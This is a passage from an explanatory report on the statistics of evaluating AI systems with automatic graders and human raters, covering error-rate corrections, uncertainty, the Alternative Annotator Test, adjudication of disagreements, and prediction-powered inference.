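The correction restores the right order only if it uses separate error rates for each system. If the team measured the rates on A's answers and used them for B too, B's corrected score would be 68%. Any single pair of rates would leave B ahead, because applying the same correction to both scores doesn't change their order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a grader's error rates across models assumes that those rates are the same for each model. That is doubtful when one system writes more persuasively than another.

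To estimate the rates, the team needs a sample of answers whose correctness it has established independently, for example by checking good sources. It then compares the ordinary raters' verdicts with the established ones, using the right answers to estimate *a* and the wrong answers to estimate *f*. The raters shouldn't know which answers are in the sample, or they may take more care over them.

Researchers can test raters by planting claims they already know to be true or false. *DeepFact* (2026) hid such claims among those that specialists with PhD-level knowledge were checking in AI research reports. The planted claims made up a quarter of the items, and four in five of them were false. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences to imitate errors they had seen models make. A set like this is an efficient way to measure how often raters accept false claims, but planted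 errors may be easier or harder to spot than a system's own.

Choosing a sample by the raters' verdicts can distort the estimated error rates. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) sampled equal numbers of answers that a grader had accepted and rejected, which is a reasonable way to measure agreement. But suppose a team checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers and finds five mistakes in each group. The false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that raters accept, is 5% in this sample. If raters accept 90% of all answers, though, the overall rate is about 32%, because accepted answers are nine times as common as rejected ones outside the sample. The team has to weight the two groups by their real sizes before calculating the rates.

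#### How uncertainty carries through

The error rates are estimates, and their uncertainty adds to that of the score. If *p* is the score on *n* rated answers, and the trusted sample has *r* right and *w* wrong answers, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*w* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*r*] / (*a* − *f*)²

Suppose the team has 1,000 rated answers from each system, plus a trusted sample of 100 right answers and 100 wrong answers from each. The corrected shares are 60% for A, give or take 6.7 points, and 58% for B, give or take 9.6 points. The correction removes B's false lead, but the margins of error are too wide for the team to tell which system is better.

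Confirming A's two-point lead would take about 4,900 trusted checks per system, even with unlimited ordinary ratings. Scoring the systems directly with trusted checks alone would take slightly fewer, 4,600 per system.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction is worth using only when the grader is right at least 85% of the time. Below that, the same human labels would give a more precise score on their own. A grader that is right 90% of the time helps only if the system's true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. One was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

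The correction is most sensitive to error when raters accept right answers (*a*) and wrong answers (*f*) at similar rates. If they accept 75% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a one-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. If they accept wrong answers more often than right ones, the score falls as the system gets more answers right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the method's assumption that raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

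Kim and colleagues used the correction in their study of peer review, where GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of criticisms were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and the error rates each time, so that their intervals included the uncertainty from both.

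A few more wrong matches would change the corrected figure a lot. If the model called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1% with three wrong matches among the 94, but 4.5% with six.

### When is a small lead real?

If careful people would dispute 4% of the labels on two systems' answers, each system's score could be off by four points. In the worst case, where every disputed label favours the same system, the gap between them could be off by eight. Usually some of the errors cancel, but the scores alone don't show how many, so a two-point lead on *TruthfulQA*, where an estimated 2–6% of labels are disputed, isn't enough evidence that one system is better. The error could also be larger than the disputed share, because people don't dispute a label when they all make the same mistake.

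Comparisons between two systems are considerably more reliable when both answer the same questions. Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and give the same answer to 850 of them. Labelling errors on those 850 can't affect the gap between their scores, provided both systems get the same label on each question. Only the other 150 can affect it, which is few enough for the team to check both answers to each against good sources. Using the same questions also removes much of the luck in which questions the test happened to include. If A alone is right on 60 of the 150 and B alone on 40, A leads by two points, with a margin of error of about 2.0 points. With separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 4.3 points.

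Large samples help when the errors are random and affect both systems equally, because such errors shrink the lead by a fixed proportion and enough data will still reveal it. They don't correct errors that affect one system more than the other. With 100,000 ratings of each system, the evidence for B's false six-point lead would look overwhelming.

### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

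Researchers often report how well an automatic grader matches the majority verdict of human raters. It's hard to say whether 80% agreement is good, because individual raters don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the grader with each rater.

1. At least three people and the grader rate the same items, ideally 50 to 100 of them.
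2. The researcher leaves out one person and, for each item, calculates what share of the remaining people the grader agrees with. The left-out person gets the same calculation.
3. Whichever of the two agrees with more of the others wins the item. Both get credit for a tie.
4. A statistical test asks whether the grader's share of credited items is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
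5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts for the number of tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose two people and the grader accept an answer, and a third person, Zoe, rejects it. When the test leaves out Zoe, the grader agrees with both of the others and she agrees with neither, so the grader wins the item. When it leaves out one of the other two, that person and the grader gave the same verdict, so they tie.

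The allowance reflects the lower cost of automatic ratings and lets an automatic grader pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it is compared with. Suppose a person wins 12 of 100 items, the grader wins 8 and they tie on the rest. The grader then beats that person under the allowance for experts but not under the one for crowdworkers. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more to hire, which is a sensible way to manage a budget but a poor reason to accept more errors.

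Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. The tasks ranged from judging sentiment in restaurant reviews to identifying features of skin lesions. With plain instructions, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset, and at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where annotators compare chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where they rate summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt allowed two models to pass on part of SummEval.

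SummEval also showed that a grader can pass the test by accepting nearly everything when most answers are rated correct. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with the source, 89% of the majority scores were the top mark. A small model, Mistral 7B, passed this part of the test largely because it also gave most summaries the top mark. If a person accepts 90% of answers, a grader that accepts them all will disagree on only 10%, so it can score at most 0.1 below that person, well within the allowance for experts. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer verdicts more weight.

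*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for projects where different people rate different items. The test draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the grader's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The grader passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of repeated draws. Eighteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, were tested as graders. They passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

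Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because a grader that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Ana and Ben, the invented raters who agreed on 85% of answers, had an alpha of 0.13.

### Agreement can't show that a grader is better

A grader's rate of agreement with a panel's majority does not determine the grader's accuracy. Suppose the majority is right on 90 of 100 answers and a grader agrees with it on 90. The grader is right on all 100 if the ten disagreements are the majority's ten mistakes, but on only 80 if the majority was right on all ten.

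Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their own measure for comparing graders, a grader that always copies the majority verdict gets the highest possible score on tasks with fixed categories. A grader that was always correct would lose credit wherever the majority was wrong. In the setup where Wen's raters were wrong more often than right, such a grader would have disagreed with most of their ratings.

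The result can also depend on the rating form. Guerdan and colleagues showed that forced choices can favour the worse grader. A consistent grader can also be inaccurate. Tiwari had two small graders score each reply three times on a 100-point scale. One repeated its exact score on 97% of replies, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than people's and correlated with them at only 0.28.

To show that a grader is more accurate than people, researchers need answers with known labels. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test by comparing both the grader and each person with those labels and removing the allowance. Comparing the grader with each person separately also avoids a misleading average. If a grader scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the grader beats the human average of 60 but outscores only one of the three people.

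Omar and colleagues knew the correct labels for one dataset, CIFAR-10H, in which people say what small photographs show. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that agreement is a useful guide to accuracy when people are nearly always right. We can't conclude much from it about hard factual questions, where people may share a false belief.

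### Who is right when people and graders disagree?

Several studies have asked another person to settle disagreements between people and graders. That person often sides with the grader, but this is partly because of how the studies were designed.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. When people judged from scratch, they matched GPT-4o 56% of the time. An independent person then judged 537 disagreements. In those where the first person had judged from scratch, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first person 31% of the time, and chose the third label 18% of the time.

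Some of the human errors were oversights. One judge marked a sentence about the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as unsupported, though the passage gave both ages. Other judges seemed to rely on what they already knew instead of the passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing.

But the independent judge was also more lenient. In the disputed cases, this judge chose "full support" half the time, while the original judges chose "no support" 47% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient than the original judges overall, so a lenient judge would agree with it more often even if GPT-4o understood the passages no better than they did. To separate leniency from accuracy, several people would have to settle the disputed cases under a stricter definition of partial support.

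In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed cases where the human label on a news summary conflicted with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or both. When both models disagreed with the human label, the final label matched the models' in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. The two reviewers, both members of the research team, saw the models' reasons before deciding. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was set by majority vote, with one vote each for the two reviewers, the two models and the original label, so one reviewer's agreement with both models was enough to overturn the original label.

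A blind review is more convincing. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person reviewed 69 disagreements between two automatic graders, GPT-6 and JEV, without seeing their verdicts or the benchmark's labels. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 cases and JEV in one, and couldn't decide in 11. The undecided cases included 7 of the 22 knowledge questions but only 4 of the 47 questions on reasoning, coding and maths. Even a careful reviewer may be unable to settle a factual dispute without good sources.

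Like the audits of answer keys, these reviews miss errors that people and graders share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) points out this limitation in its own check. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) included a few such errors in its review. Of the 834 sections of medical text that it sent for review, 402 had divided the original annotators, 389 had been flagged only by an automatic grader, and 35 contained planted errors that both the annotators and the grader had missed. Most of the reviewed sections turned out to contain an error.

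### Combining a few human ratings with many automatic ones

A team doesn't have to choose between people and graders. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small human sample to correct a large automatic one:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on everything − grader's score on the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the grader affects the estimate. At 0 the team ignores the grader, and at 1 the team makes the full adjustment. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to the value that gives the most precise estimate.

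Suppose people accept 60% of 200 answers, and the grader accepts 66% of the same 200 but 64% of all 10,000. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 60 + (64 − 66), or 58%. If the grader and the people disagree on 10% of answers, the margin of error falls from 6.8 points to 4.4. Achieving that margin without the grader would take nearly 500 human ratings.

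A weaker grader adds much less. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. If the votes had only two outcomes, split evenly, adding the grader with the best choice of λ would improve precision as much as collecting about 16% more human votes. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human votes alone. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 would judge as people did.

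The sample that humans grade also has to resemble the full set. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 75% of the sample answers are right, the grader's errors cancel and it also gives a score of 75%, so it seems to need no adjustment. If only 50% of the full set is right, the grader scores it at 60%, and the combined estimate stays at 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50%, because it only needs the grader's two error rates to be the same in the sample and the full set. Drawing the sample at random from the full set avoids the problem.

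Voting arenas may deliberately break this rule by using earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built this way.

These methods estimate the score a system would get if people rated every answer. Raters mark 38% of system B's wrong answers as correct, so its combined estimate would settle at 71% however many automatic ratings the team added. It would settle at 58% only if the labels on the small sample came from checks against good evidence.
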